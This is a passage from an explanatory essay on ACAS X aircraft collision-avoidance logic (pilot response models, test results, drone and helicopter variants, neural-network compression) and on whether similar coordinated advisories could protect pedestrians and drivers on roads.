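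The early prototype also never issued a new advisory in the last five seconds. It assumed that the pilot took exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert at that point would have incurred a penalty without changing the outcome.

### Pilots who respond late

Pilots take different amounts of time to respond, and the model can include this variation. For example, it can give the pilot a probability of 0.2 of starting to respond in each second after the alert. The average delay is then 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 seconds, the same as the TCAS assumption. Within five seconds, 67 percent of pilots have begun to respond (1 − 0.8⁵), and after ten seconds 11 percent still have not. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer used nearly the same model in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, but they let the pilot respond in the same second as the alert, so a probability of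 one in six gives the five-second average. For a later change of advisory they used one in four, which gives an average of three seconds.

Allowing for variation in pilots' response times makes late alerts worthwhile, because some pilots will react at once, and early alerts more valuable, because others will be slow. To give 90 percent of pilots time to begin, an alert would have to come 11 seconds before the manoeuvre must start, instead of 5. The system can't always allow that much time, because its model also penalises alerts. In simulations by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, tables that allowed for this variation issued alerts in 13 percent of encounters, compared with 11.5 percent for a table that assumed a fixed delay.

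They also had to decide how the modelled pilot behaves when the advisory changes. In one version, a pilot who has not yet responded to the new advisory ignores the old one as well, while in another the pilot keeps following the old one. A descending pilot who has just received "climb" is more dangerous in the second version, so the table built from it reverses advisories in more situations to allow for the delay.

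The equipment also checks whether the pilot is responding. Each second, it compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speeds expected if the pilot is or isn't following the advisory, and updates the probability of each. In one simulated encounter, the system issued an advisory to descend and strengthened it two seconds later. The pilot responded three seconds after that, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS issued its first advisory six seconds later than the new logic did, and the result was a near-collision.

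To measure the effect of the pilot model, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from nine months of American radar data. They tested each system with pilots who behaved as its designers assumed and with pilots who did not.

| Simulated pilots | Table built for varying pilots | Table built for a fixed delay | TCAS 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond after exactly 5 seconds | 5.9 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
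| Vary, and ignore the old advisory when it changes | 7.2 | 14.0 | 26.9 |
| Vary, and keep flying the old advisory when it changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 20.6 |

*Near mid-air collisions per 100,000 simulated encounters*

When pilots responded on time, the table built for on-time responses had almost no advantage over the other, and the difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the margin of error. When pilots did not respond on time, it left between 1.4 and 2 times as many near-collisions as the other table. TCAS did worse than either table throughout, and its risk roughly doubled when pilots did not respond on time.

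The model still assumes better pilot responses than European radar data show. It varies when pilots start to manoeuvre but not how firmly they do so, and the EUROCONTROL radar study found that 31 percent of responses were too weak. The model also assumes that every pilot eventually responds in the right direction, which the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen did not do.

### How much better than TCAS?

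The measured advantage over TCAS has shrunk as the tests have become more realistic. In the 2011 report, a million simulated head-on encounters produced 3 near-collisions with the new logic and 169 with TCAS, and the new logic issued about 30 percent fewer alerts. But the simulated aircraft moved according to the same random model used to compute the new logic. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warned that they had designed these encounters as a stress test and that the results did not estimate performance in real airspace. In the encounters based on radar data, shown in the table above, TCAS had two to four times as many near-collisions as the logic built for pilots whose responses vary.

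By 2012 the developers had also tuned the system to avoid advisories that pilots would dislike, such as unnecessary reversals. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without any, of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS. The remaining risk with ACAS X was therefore a little more than half that with TCAS. ACAS X issued 40 percent fewer alerts overall, including 56 percent fewer when aircraft intentionally passed 500 feet apart and 78 percent fewer at 1,000 feet. In one of those 500-foot encounters, TCAS issued an advisory to descend through the intruder's altitude, reversed it to a climb two seconds later and then issued "level off". ACAS X issued only "do not descend", and the crew probably did not intend to descend.

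ACAS X performed worse than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, issuing 10,363 advisories to TCAS's 7,580. Its model did not include such approaches, so it treated an aircraft approaching the next runway like any other intruder that might swerve. The developers proposed a separate table for that aircraft, while the normal table would cover all other traffic. The version for such special operations is ACAS Xo.

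The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes the later tests of ACAS Xa. Tuning took 15 months and alternated between simulation and changes to the logic. Two series of test flights staged 279 encounters, followed by nine months of airline-type operations across the United States. Those flights led to changes in the traffic advisories and tracking software. The developers also used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program searches for the most likely chain of events that ends in a near-collision. This method finds weaknesses that random simulation would reach only after a very large number of runs.

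### Turns for drones, and the trouble with speed

Some aircraft cannot climb at 1,500 feet per minute, so ACAS Xu, for large unmanned aircraft, and ACAS sXu, for small ones, give gentler vertical advisories. They also advise turns, as a rate in degrees per second. TCAS could not do this because its antenna measured bearing too poorly, but ADS-B broadcasts now supply position and velocity directly. The decision process has the same form, and its state consists of the distance, bearing and relative heading of the intruder, both speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

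ACAS Xr extends the method to helicopters and to the electric air taxis in development. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on NASA flights with a modified Sikorsky S-76B that ended in October 2023. In January 2025, an American Eagle regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS worked as intended, and cite the collision as a reason to equip helicopters.

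Air taxi operators would prefer their aircraft to stay in narrow corridors, so some people have proposed advisories that change only speed. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) built a speed-only table and compared it with the turning and climbing versions. In cruising flight, the speed-only table's risk ratio was 6 to 69 times higher. It also alerted three to four times as often and missed ICAO's safety targets.

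The main reason is that speed changes act slowly. The study allowed an acceleration of one-sixteenth of g, about 2 feet per second squared, for passenger comfort. At that rate an aircraft takes about 22 seconds to shift its position 500 feet, the horizontal limit for a near-collision. A standard climb gains the 100 feet needed vertically in under six seconds. When two aircraft meet head-on, slowing down only postpones the collision. The same applies to overtaking if the aircraft behind cannot slow down enough in time.

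Speed advisories alone did no better for an aircraft starting from a hover, with a risk ratio of 0.209, compared with 0.172 for turns and 0.028 for climbs and descents. Adding speed advisories to either of the other kinds lowered the risk slightly but caused many more alerts. The 2025 review adds that speed changes may be more useful earlier, to keep aircraft well apart before any collision warning is needed.

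### Squeezing the table into a neural network

The table grows with every variable added to the state. The grid in the speed study has 15.6 billion states, about 1,800 times as many as the vertical prototype has, and each state needs a cost for every action. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables. A network stores the adjustable numbers in a formula instead of every table entry, so it takes up far less memory.

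The network's costs are approximate, however, and small errors can change a decision. In one encounter from the 2011 report, the expected cost was 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for "climb". An error of 0.001 could have delayed the alert. Engineers can inspect any entry in a table, but a network also gives answers between the points they tested, and some of those could be badly wrong.

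Formal verification can prove that a neural network obeys a rule for a whole range of inputs at once. Katz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the network must recommend an upward advisory whenever both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Many such networks consist of units that are active when the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. An active unit outputs that sum, and an inactive one outputs zero. As long as the same units are active, the whole network behaves like one linear formula, which a program can check exactly. The program has to cover every combination of active and inactive units that can occur, and the hard part is ruling out large groups of combinations together. It ends with either a proof or a specific situation in which the network breaks the rule.

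The compressed ACAS X tables became one of the first test cases for this field, and researchers have since applied the methods to other safety-critical systems. Such a proof covers only the specified property. It cannot show that the tracking software has located the intruder correctly or that the pilot will follow the advisory.

### Where ACAS X stands in late 2026

Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa, but airlines don't have to replace TCAS with it. The American technical standard took effect on 28 February 2020, and in March 2022 the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs. A later FAA presentation recorded no certifications under the new standard. The European regulation that accepts either system took effect on 10 March 2025. FlightGlobal called it the first major change to the European requirements since TCAS II version 7.1 became compulsory in 2015.

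In May 2026, Bianco pointed out in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the FAA had approved the system years earlier and described it as augmented by artificial intelligence. The approval allows manufacturers to build the equipment but does not show that many aircraft carry it. The approved system does not learn in flight, because its table stays fixed until engineers issue a new one. Most airliners almost certainly still carried TCAS II in late 2026, as did the two that met off Western Sahara that July.

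## Whether a road collision can be foreseen in time for advice

A road system modelled on TCAS would tell a driver and a pedestrian what to do and make sure that the two instructions fitted together. For that to work, five things would have to be true:

1. The system can foresee a collision early enough for people to act on advice.
2. The possible moves can be paired, so that one person's instruction suits the other's.
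3. People obey the instructions.
4. Both parties carry the equipment and can trust each other's messages.
5. Advice does better than a system that acts by itself, such as automatic braking.

Sharma and Claudel (2016), in *Short range networks of wearables for safer mobility in smart cities*, proposed a system much like TCAS for road users. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would wear smart glasses and watches that shared their positions. A central computer would look for collisions and send each person a resolution advisory, which the glasses would display as a suggested path. If someone did not follow it, the system would reverse the advice, as TCAS does. The prototype could show a wearer where another person was, but the advisories were still only planned. The unsolved problems included predicting people's paths, which the system would have to do before it could advise anyone.

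### A pedestrian near the kerb

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, while a pedestrian walks towards the road at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second. If neither changes speed, they will meet in the middle of the lane, 1.6 metres from the kerb. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an instruction, and the car then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. The distance it needs has two parts:

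- During the reaction time the car travels 13.9 × 1.5 = 20.8 metres.
- While braking it travels 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) = 12.1 metres.

The car needs about 33 metres in total to stop, a distance it covers in 2.4 seconds at its original speed, so the driver must receive the instruction at least 2.4 seconds before the collision. At that moment the pedestrian is 3.3 metres from the meeting point and still on the pavement, 1.7 metres short of the kerb. Someone who is going to stop and wait looks just the same, because even a person who slows down gently, at 0.6 metres per second squared, can stop from walking pace in 1.6 metres.

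If the system waits until the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the danger is certain, but only 1.1 seconds remain before the collision. The car is then 16 metres away and will travel 21 metres before the driver brakes, so it hits the pedestrian at full speed. A warning two seconds before the collision would reduce the impact speed only to about 33 km/h.

The time needed depends less on speed than one might expect, because most of it is reaction time:

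| Car's speed (km/h) | Reaction distance (m) | Braking distance (m) | Latest useful instruction (seconds before collision) | Pedestrian's distance from the meeting point (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 70 | 29.2 | 23.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 41.7 | 48.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

Published estimates are similar or longer. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, calculate 2.5 to 3.4 seconds for speeds between 30 and 70 km/h, using the braking that regulations require of every new car. Malinverno, Avino and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance*, simulated a system that collected positions over the mobile phone network and sent alerts. They concluded that at 50 km/h an alert three seconds ahead was too late and that a driver needed at least four. Part of the difference arises because their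 test required the time left to exceed the car's stopping time. This is stricter than necessary, because a braking car takes longer to reach the meeting point than one that keeps its speed.

Early equipment fell short of both figures. *Crash warning for connected cars?* (2008) describes Reposit, a European prototype that let cars exchange their satellite-derived positions. It quotes Reposit's coordinator as saying that the system predicted collisions one to three seconds ahead, and it gives two seconds as the useful minimum.

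Instructing the pedestrian instead of the driver gains no time. Malinverno and colleagues point out that someone on foot can stop almost at once. But a pedestrian who takes the same 1.5 seconds to react walks 2.1 metres before responding and perhaps another 0.3 while stopping. To stay clear of a car 1.8 metres wide, they must stop at least 0.9 metres short of the middle of its path. The total is 3.3 metres, or 2.4 seconds of walking, the same time the driver needs.

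Two jets at cruising altitude get 35 seconds, about fifteen times as long. TCAS has a similar problem with aircraft that are about to level off. But an airline crew can fly thousands of hours without a resolution advisory, whereas a driver may pass several people near the kerb in a minute.

A 35-second warning would not help road users either. At that point the car is almost half a kilometre from the collision point and the pedestrian is 49 metres from it, perhaps in a shop or around a corner, and may not yet have decided to cross.

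A system that detects a person early must therefore also foresee the collision in time. Vinkestijn and You cite the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system did not recognise that a collision was coming until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Everywhere the pedestrian could be

A system can avoid guessing what a pedestrian will do by allowing for everything they could do. The reachable set is every position the pedestrian could occupy after t seconds, given where they are, how fast they are moving and how quickly they can change speed or direction. If the car would be within this set at that time, a collision is possible; otherwise, the car is safe as long as the assumed limits are right.

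In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues assume that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared in any direction and moves no faster than 2 metres per second. From these limits they predict the positions a pedestrian could reach up to two seconds ahead. In recordings of 11 real pedestrians, the predictions included every position the pedestrians went on to occupy.

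In the kerb example, these limits put the pedestrian between 1.6 and 4.4 metres ahead after 2.4 seconds. At 1.6 metres they are standing at the kerb, and at 4.4 metres they are past the middle of the lane. A system that alerted whenever this range overlapped the car's path would therefore alert both for a pedestrian who waits and for one the car hits.

The limits may also be too tight, because people can stop or turn abruptly. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, label critical pedestrians using a circle whose radius is speed multiplied by time. For their own danger measure they assume 2.8 metres per second, because they would rather overestimate. Over 2.4 seconds that gives a radius of nearly 7 metres, enough to include anyone on the near pavement and many people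 on the far one. Because a bicycle cannot turn on the spot, they give cyclists a wedge of 22.5 degrees to either side instead.

A collision with a pedestrian is harder to predict further ahead, because the area the pedestrian could reach grows with the square of the time. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, that area is about 35 square metres after 2.4 seconds, 620 after ten seconds, and 7,500, about the size of a football pitch, after 35 seconds. An aircraft's possible positions also spread out with time, but the nearest other aircraft is usually miles away.

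Sharma and Claudel expected that alerts based on reachable sets would treat almost every driving situation as a collision risk, and that people would end up ignoring the system or switching it off. In *Reducing unnecessary alerts in pedestrian protection systems based on P2V communications* (2024), Soto, Jimenez and colleagues simulated an 800 by 700 metre area of central Madrid with about 500 cars and between 300 and 700 pedestrians whose phones broadcast their positions. Their simplest rule, a rough substitute for a reachable set, alerted the driver to any pedestrian within a fixed distance. Drivers were under alert for 34 percent of the trip with a distance of 40 metres and the fewest pedestrians, and for 71 percent with 100 metres and the most pedestrians. Even the 40-metre distance could not be shortened much, because a car at 50 km/h covers it in 2.9 seconds.

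Their best rule alerted only when the pedestrian was within 10 metres of a crossing ahead. This reduced the time under alert to between 10 and 33 percent. The rule caught every dangerous situation in the simulation, but the simulated pedestrians crossed only at crossings. It would miss a person who stepped out between crossings, as in the kerb example.

Other researchers have made the reachable set smaller by ruling out unlikely behaviour. Koschi and colleagues assume that pedestrians obey traffic rules until they break one, so a person on the pavement is expected to stay off the road unless they are too close to the kerb to stop in time. At a gentle deceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared, the pedestrian in the example reaches that point 1.6 metres from the kerb, almost exactly when the driver must be told. But people who walk briskly up to a kerb and then stop a little more firmly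 also pass that point, so the driver would be warned about them too.

Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, sorted recorded paths at a junction in Tianjin, China, by behaviour, such as crossing straight ahead or not crossing. For each behaviour, they used only the matching paths to compute the set of positions a pedestrian could reach up to nine seconds ahead. For one pedestrian at a corner, the area fell from about 650 square metres to 64 if the person was going straight across. The smaller sets contained the pedestrian's true position about 91 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the larger ones. The safety guarantee also holds only if the system has identified the right behaviour, which is uncertain while the pedestrian is at the kerb.

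### How well computers predict pedestrians

Researchers have tested two kinds of prediction. One kind forecasts where a pedestrian will be, and the other whether the pedestrian will cross.

Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, forecast pedestrians' positions 2.4 seconds ahead using drone recordings of a junction without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. They gave a neural network 1.6 seconds of each pedestrian's movement, the time to collision with nearby vehicles, and whether the person was in a crossing area. For pedestrians it had not been trained on, its forecasts were off by 0.49 metres on average.

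That is accurate enough to be useful for someone who keeps walking, but 9.6 percent of the forecasts were wrong by more than a metre, and those were off by 1.54 metres on average. In the kerb example, a pedestrian who stops ends up about 1.6 metres from one who keeps walking, so if the network predicted the wrong decision, its error would be about that large. The average over all forecasts also includes people walking steadily along the pavement, who are easy to predict and not in danger.

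Vinkestijn and You built a system that takes about half a second of video from a car's camera and predicts whether a pedestrian marked in it will cross. One part of the system uses the movement of the pedestrian and the car. The other is a vision-language model, an AI that can answer questions about images. It is instructed to check seven clues, such as whether the person is looking at the road.

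The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who crosses than to one who does not. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On recordings from Toronto, where they had trained it, the system's AUC was 0.89 three seconds ahead and 0.84 four seconds ahead. At three seconds it was right about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for always answering "will not cross".

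The best version scored only 0.57 at three seconds and 0.63 at four on JAAD, a collection of clips from other places in North America and Europe. The four-second test contained just 59 examples, so that figure is uncertain. Several earlier methods did no better than guessing on the same clips. A system for drivers would have to work on streets it had never been trained on, so these results are a better guide to its performance than the Toronto ones.

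The Toronto recordings also show that movement is a poor clue four seconds before the event. At that point, 38 percent of the people who would cross were moving towards the road, compared with 30 percent of those who would not. Head direction was more informative, as 73 percent of those who would cross had their head turned to the road, compared with 37 percent of the others.

The vision-language model's most useful clue was the car's own speed. Without it, the model's AUC at four seconds fell from 0.78 to 0.70, the largest drop from removing any one clue. Drivers often slow down because they have noticed someone about to cross, so part of the prediction may come from the driver's own reaction. If so, the system would do worse when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian, which is when an instruction is most needed.

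Predictions also become less accurate over the time range that matters most. In *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025), accuracy was lower for predictions made two to three seconds ahead than for those made one to two seconds ahead. It fell from 90 to 85 percent on the Toronto recordings and from 74 to 68 percent on a set of clips from JAAD.

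### How many alerts would be false

Even an accurate predictor gives mostly false alerts if the event it predicts is rare. Let p be the share of encounters that are dangerous, c the share of those that the system catches, and f the share of harmless encounters that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of alerts that are right = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Data from real driving give a starting value for p. For *Pedestrian Behavior Analysis Using 110-Car Naturalistic Driving Data in USA*, Du, Yang and colleagues put cameras in 110 cars around Indianapolis, starting in March 2012. In about 15,000 hours of driving, they found 9,097 encounters with pedestrians and judged 773 of them, or 8.5 percent, to be potential conflicts.

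Suppose a system catches 90 percent of the dangerous encounters and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. That is better than the Toronto result, since an AUC of 0.89 corresponds roughly to catching 80 percent and wrongly flagging 20. If every potential conflict counts as dangerous, the system gives 696 correct alerts and 832 false ones. But drivers and pedestrians resolve most conflicts without help. If one conflict in a hundred would end in a collision without an alert, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 8 encounters would be dangerous. The system would catch 7 of them and give about 909 false alerts, or roughly 125 for each useful one. For half of its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless encounter in 1,250.

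The 909 false alerts over 15,000 hours come to one every 16 hours of driving, which a driver might tolerate. The researchers probably missed many pedestrians, since people checked only the video frames that software had picked out, but the calculation shows that the number of false alerts depends on where someone drives. In the Madrid simulation with 500 pedestrians, the best rule with a 40-metre threshold gave each driver 6.4 alerts in a trip of just over two minutes. That is about 3,200 alerts for 285 dangerous situations, or 11 for each. Soto and colleagues counted a situation as dangerous when an approaching car came within 5 metres of a pedestrian at a crossing, so even these were not collisions.

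Alerts would be warranted more often if the system gave them only in the riskiest circumstances. Du and colleagues judged 20 percent of encounters with people crossing the road to be potential conflicts, against 3 percent for people standing still. But the system can confirm that someone is crossing only after they have stepped into the road. The average time to collision in the conflicts was 3.84 seconds, less than the 4.0 seconds needed by a system that tracks a pedestrian for 1.6 seconds, as the Aachen network does, and then gives the driver 2.4 seconds.

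Changing the alert threshold mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested several measures of danger on simulated accidents. They had labelled some pedestrians as critical by fixed rules, such as whether the person could reach the car's path. The results for pedestrians were:

| Measure | Critical pedestrians it caught | Share of its alerts that were right |
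|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, if both keep moving as they are | 3% | 99% |
| Time to accident, counted from the start of an evasive manoeuvre | 97% | 9% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of minimum safe distances | 28% | 61% |
| The researchers' own measure, based on reachable positions | 45% | 96% |

Time to collision, the road equivalent of tau, was nearly always right when it gave an alert, but it missed almost everyone who was not already on a collision course. The researchers' own measure did best overall, partly because it resembles the rules they used for labelling, but it still missed more than half of the critical pedestrians.

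In the simulation by Malinverno and colleagues, about 80 percent of the alerts between cars and pedestrians were false. They argue that many of these situations were still dangerous, since in half of them the car and the pedestrian came within about 2 metres of each other. But in a city, cars routinely pass that close to people waiting at the kerb. TCAS also gives many unnecessary RAs, but each pilot rarely receives one and trains for them. Drivers who heard several unnecessary alerts on every trip would soon pay less attention to them.

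### Conflicts that are predictable for longer

Supporters of road advisories can reply that the pedestrian near the kerb is the hardest case. In some other conflicts, one vehicle is moving fast along a fixed route while the other road user has not yet started a manoeuvre. The system then needs to predict only that vehicle's movement, and it can advise the other road user to wait.

Suppose a driver waiting at a stop sign to cross a fast rural road needs to travel 12 metres to clear the oncoming lane and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. That takes 3.5 seconds, or 5 with reaction time. A car approaching at 100 km/h is 139 metres away 5 seconds before it reaches the junction. Its driver might brake or turn off first, but either would give the waiting driver more room. A driver who waits because of a wrong prediction loses a few seconds.

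*New and Emerging Applications*, published by the World Road Association (PIARC), describes an existing system of this kind, which the University of Minnesota developed for rural dual carriageways. Roadside sensors track traffic on the main road, and a sign warns the driver at the stop sign when the gaps are too small. The researchers installed it at three junctions in Minnesota and one in Wisconsin, and Minnesota then began to install a refined version more widely. The system needs no equipment in either car, and it advises only one driver, as TCAS advises only one crew when the other aircraft has no TCAS.

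A car at 90 km/h overtaking a lorry at 70 km/h on a two-lane rural road gains 5.6 metres per second. If it must gain 50 metres to pull out, pass and return safely, it spends 9 seconds on the wrong side of the road and travels 225 metres. An oncoming car at 90 km/h covers the same distance in that time, so the road must be clear for 450 metres. If a hill hides everything beyond 300 metres, the driver cannot tell whether it is. A radio message could reveal the oncoming car, whose driver is very likely to stay in lane for the next 9 seconds, so the advice "do not overtake" could come before the manoeuvre began. This would require positions accurate enough to show which road and direction each car was on, which is easier than locating a pedestrian to within a step of the kerb.

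Radio can also help at junctions where buildings block the view. Malinverno and colleagues simulated a system that looked ten seconds ahead for cars, and its first alert came about ten seconds before most collisions between them. It detected every collision between cars, but about 14 percent of the alerts came too late for human drivers. More than 60 percent of the car-to-car alerts were false, even though the simulated cars never turned at junctions, which made the task easier than in real traffic. Ten seconds is enough time to act, but the system still cannot predict which drivers will brake.

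Advice could reach a hidden pedestrian in time, but it would not always be useful. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) cites a field test by Hussein and colleagues in which a phone-based system detected an approaching vehicle five seconds earlier than sensors in the vehicle. That would be enough time to tell a pedestrian behind a parked van to wait, because the system has to predict only the car. On a busy street, though, another car is nearly always coming, so the system would almost always be telling the pedestrian to wait. A driver warned that someone is behind the van would still not know whether that person will step out.

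## Which movements on the ground can be paired

A road system that predicts a collision in time must then find two compatible instructions. TCAS pairs a climb with a descent, but road users can only change speed or move sideways. Katz and colleagues report that speed changes do little to prevent collisions in the air. On the road, however, a car can stop within seconds and a pedestrian within a step or two, so the system can tell one to stop and the other to go.

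In the kerb example, a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second are on a collision course. While at least 2.4 seconds remain, either of them can still stop:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | Safe, but both lose time | Safe |
| Car keeps going | Safe | Collision |

When two aircraft at the same altitude can each climb or descend, two of the four combinations are safe. When a car and a pedestrian can each go or stop, three are safe, including both stopping, a default that aircraft don't have.

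A system can use this default without exchanging any messages. Suppose it tells both people to stop, and each obeys nine times in ten, independently of the other. They collide only if both disobey, which happens once in 100 encounters. If the system instead pairs its instructions as TCAS does, telling the driver to stop and the pedestrian to cross, they collide whenever the pedestrian obeys and the driver does not, which happens nine times in 100. These rates are invented, but pairing does worse whenever people obey more than half the time, because a pedestrian who obeys relies on the driver to stop. A pedestrian who watches the car would notice some of the drivers who fail to brake.

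Pairing saves time. A driver who brakes from 50 km/h at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared and then accelerates at 2 loses about six seconds, even without waiting. A pedestrian who lets one car pass loses two or three seconds. If both stop, they also have to work out who goes first, though they can do that safely while standing still.

An airline crew has no reason to prefer climbing to descending, but a driver and a pedestrian would each rather go first. Game theorists call this kind of conflict "chicken", in which each side does best if the other gives way and both do worst if neither does. Advice that regularly favours one side gives the other side a reason to ignore it.

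Fewer movements remain possible as the time left shrinks. The pedestrian needs 2.4 seconds' notice to stop whatever the car's speed, while the driver needs 2.0 seconds at 30 km/h and 3.2 at 100. At 30 km/h, only the driver can still stop for a period of 0.4 seconds, while at 100 km/h only the pedestrian can for 0.8 seconds, and "wait" is then the only useful instruction. Coordination matters most for safety once neither can stop clear of the other.

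### A pedestrian in the lane and a car that cannot stop

A driver can often steer around a person when it is too late to stop. A car 1.8 metres wide must move about 1.2 metres sideways to clear someone in the middle of its path, including some room for the person's body. In a hard swerve, with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that takes 0.8 seconds at any speed. To stop in time, the driver must brake earlier at higher speeds, starting 0.9 seconds before the car would reach the person at 50 km/h, 1.2 at 70 and 1.7 at 100. The period in which a driver can steer clear but not stop is therefore about 0.1 seconds at 50 km/h, 0.4 at 70 and 1 at 100.

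Pedestrians react in several ways to a car that appears suddenly. In *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2021) had 22 volunteers cross a virtual-reality street where a car appeared about 2.2 seconds before it would reach them. In 40 trials, pedestrians stopped or stepped back 13 times, ran forward 9 times and stepped aside at an angle twice. In the other 16, they did not notice the car and kept walking.

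Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h is one second away from a pedestrian in the middle of its lane. The pedestrian is walking from the driver's right to left at 1 metre per second, as the volunteers did. Both begin to respond at that moment. The car is 19 metres away and needs 24 metres to stop. If the driver brakes, the car reaches the pedestrian's path after 1.4 seconds at about 30 km/h. If the driver swerves 2 metres to the left without braking, it gets there after one second at about 70 km/h.

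The pedestrian's position follows from the measurements. The runners in the experiment sped up to about 1.8 metres per second almost at once. Stepping back is slower. Li, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Kinetic and Kinematic Features of Pedestrian Avoidance Behavior in Motor Vehicle Conflicts*, found that people took about a second to change from walking forward at 1 metre per second to moving back at the same speed. At the end of that second they are where they began. The table gives the distance between the middle of the car and the pedestrian when the car arrives:

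| | Pedestrian stops | Steps back | Keeps walking | Hurries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes in its lane | 0.2 m, hit at 30 km/h | 0.4 m, hit at 30 km/h | 1.4 m, clear | 2.5 m, clear |
| Car swerves left | 1.8 m, clear | 2.0 m, clear | 1.0 m, hit at 70 km/h | 0.3 m, hit at 70 km/h |

A driver's braking pairs well with a pedestrian who keeps moving, and swerving left pairs well with one who stops. Each action is dangerous when combined with the wrong response, as when two aircraft both climb, so a coordinated instruction could save someone here.

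Of the two safe pairings, the one in which the driver brakes is better when the driver does not know what the pedestrian will do. A mistake after braking leads to an impact at 30 km/h, compared with 70 km/h after swerving, and a swerve to the left also takes the car into the oncoming lane. The matching instruction to the pedestrian would be "keep going". In the experiment, 25 of the 40 reactions were to keep walking or run forward. Some of the people who stopped had not yet entered the lane, so those proportions may not hold for people in the middle of it.

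An instruction to keep going would conflict with what many pedestrians do by instinct, and their instincts were fairly good. Of the 24 who noticed the car, 17 avoided it. Those closer to the car's lane tended to run forward, and those farther away to step back. Stepping back worked in 11 of 13 cases and running forward in 6 of 9. One volunteer in the second study raised his hands to stop the car.

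There is also hardly any time for advice. On average, the pedestrians who avoided the car had 1.5 to 1.8 seconds left when they began to move, and those it hit had about 0.8. Before moving, people needed around half a second to notice the car and another 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to decide. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to receive the instruction to swerve 2.5 seconds before the meeting point, and braking would be enough if the instruction came just 0.2 seconds earlier. In practice, this kind of coordination would suit a car that steers itself.

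### Traffic behind, other pedestrians and kerbs

Stopping is a safe default for the car and the pedestrian, but not always for others nearby. Suppose a second car is following 15 metres behind the first, also at 50 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react when the first car brakes hard. The second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. A driver who keeps two seconds behind stops in time. If the second car is too close and the pedestrian is still on the pavement, the better pairing is for the pedestrian to wait and both cars to continue.

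On a road with several lanes, "cross" is a much riskier instruction than "wait". A pedestrian who waits is safe whatever the cars do, but one who crosses four lanes needs the driver in each to stop. If each driver stops 95 percent of the time, all four stop in only 81 percent of crossings. The stopped cars can also hide one that is still moving. Nie and colleagues built such a scene, with a moving vehicle behind stationary ones at a zebra crossing. The pedestrian did not notice the moving vehicle in 12 of 22 trials, and was hit in 11 of those 12.

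A car may have no safe action when two pedestrians are in its lane. If one stops and the other keeps walking, braking in lane endangers the one who stopped, and swerving left endangers the one still walking. TCAS can sometimes direct an aircraft between two intruders, but a car can pass between two pedestrians only if the gap is wider than the car.

The street also determines which manoeuvres are available. If the car in the example could swerve 2 metres to the right, it would pass behind the pedestrian and avoid a collision in all four reactions. But in a lane 3.2 metres wide, it has only 0.7 metres between its side and the kerb. Beyond the kerb there may be a grass verge, a parked van or a queue at a bus stop. A traffic island gives the pedestrian a second safe place to stop, while a barrier may prevent a step back. TCAS mostly has to allow for the ground below and the aircraft's ability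 to climb. A road system that advised swerves would need an accurate map of each street and a current picture of everyone on it.

### Right of way

Traffic rules already pair movements in advance. A driver who must give way stops and the other road user goes, and neither needs equipment. Traffic lights at a crossing give both sides paired instructions, red for cars and green for pedestrians. Many also briefly show red to everyone between phases, which relies on both sides being able to stop as a default.

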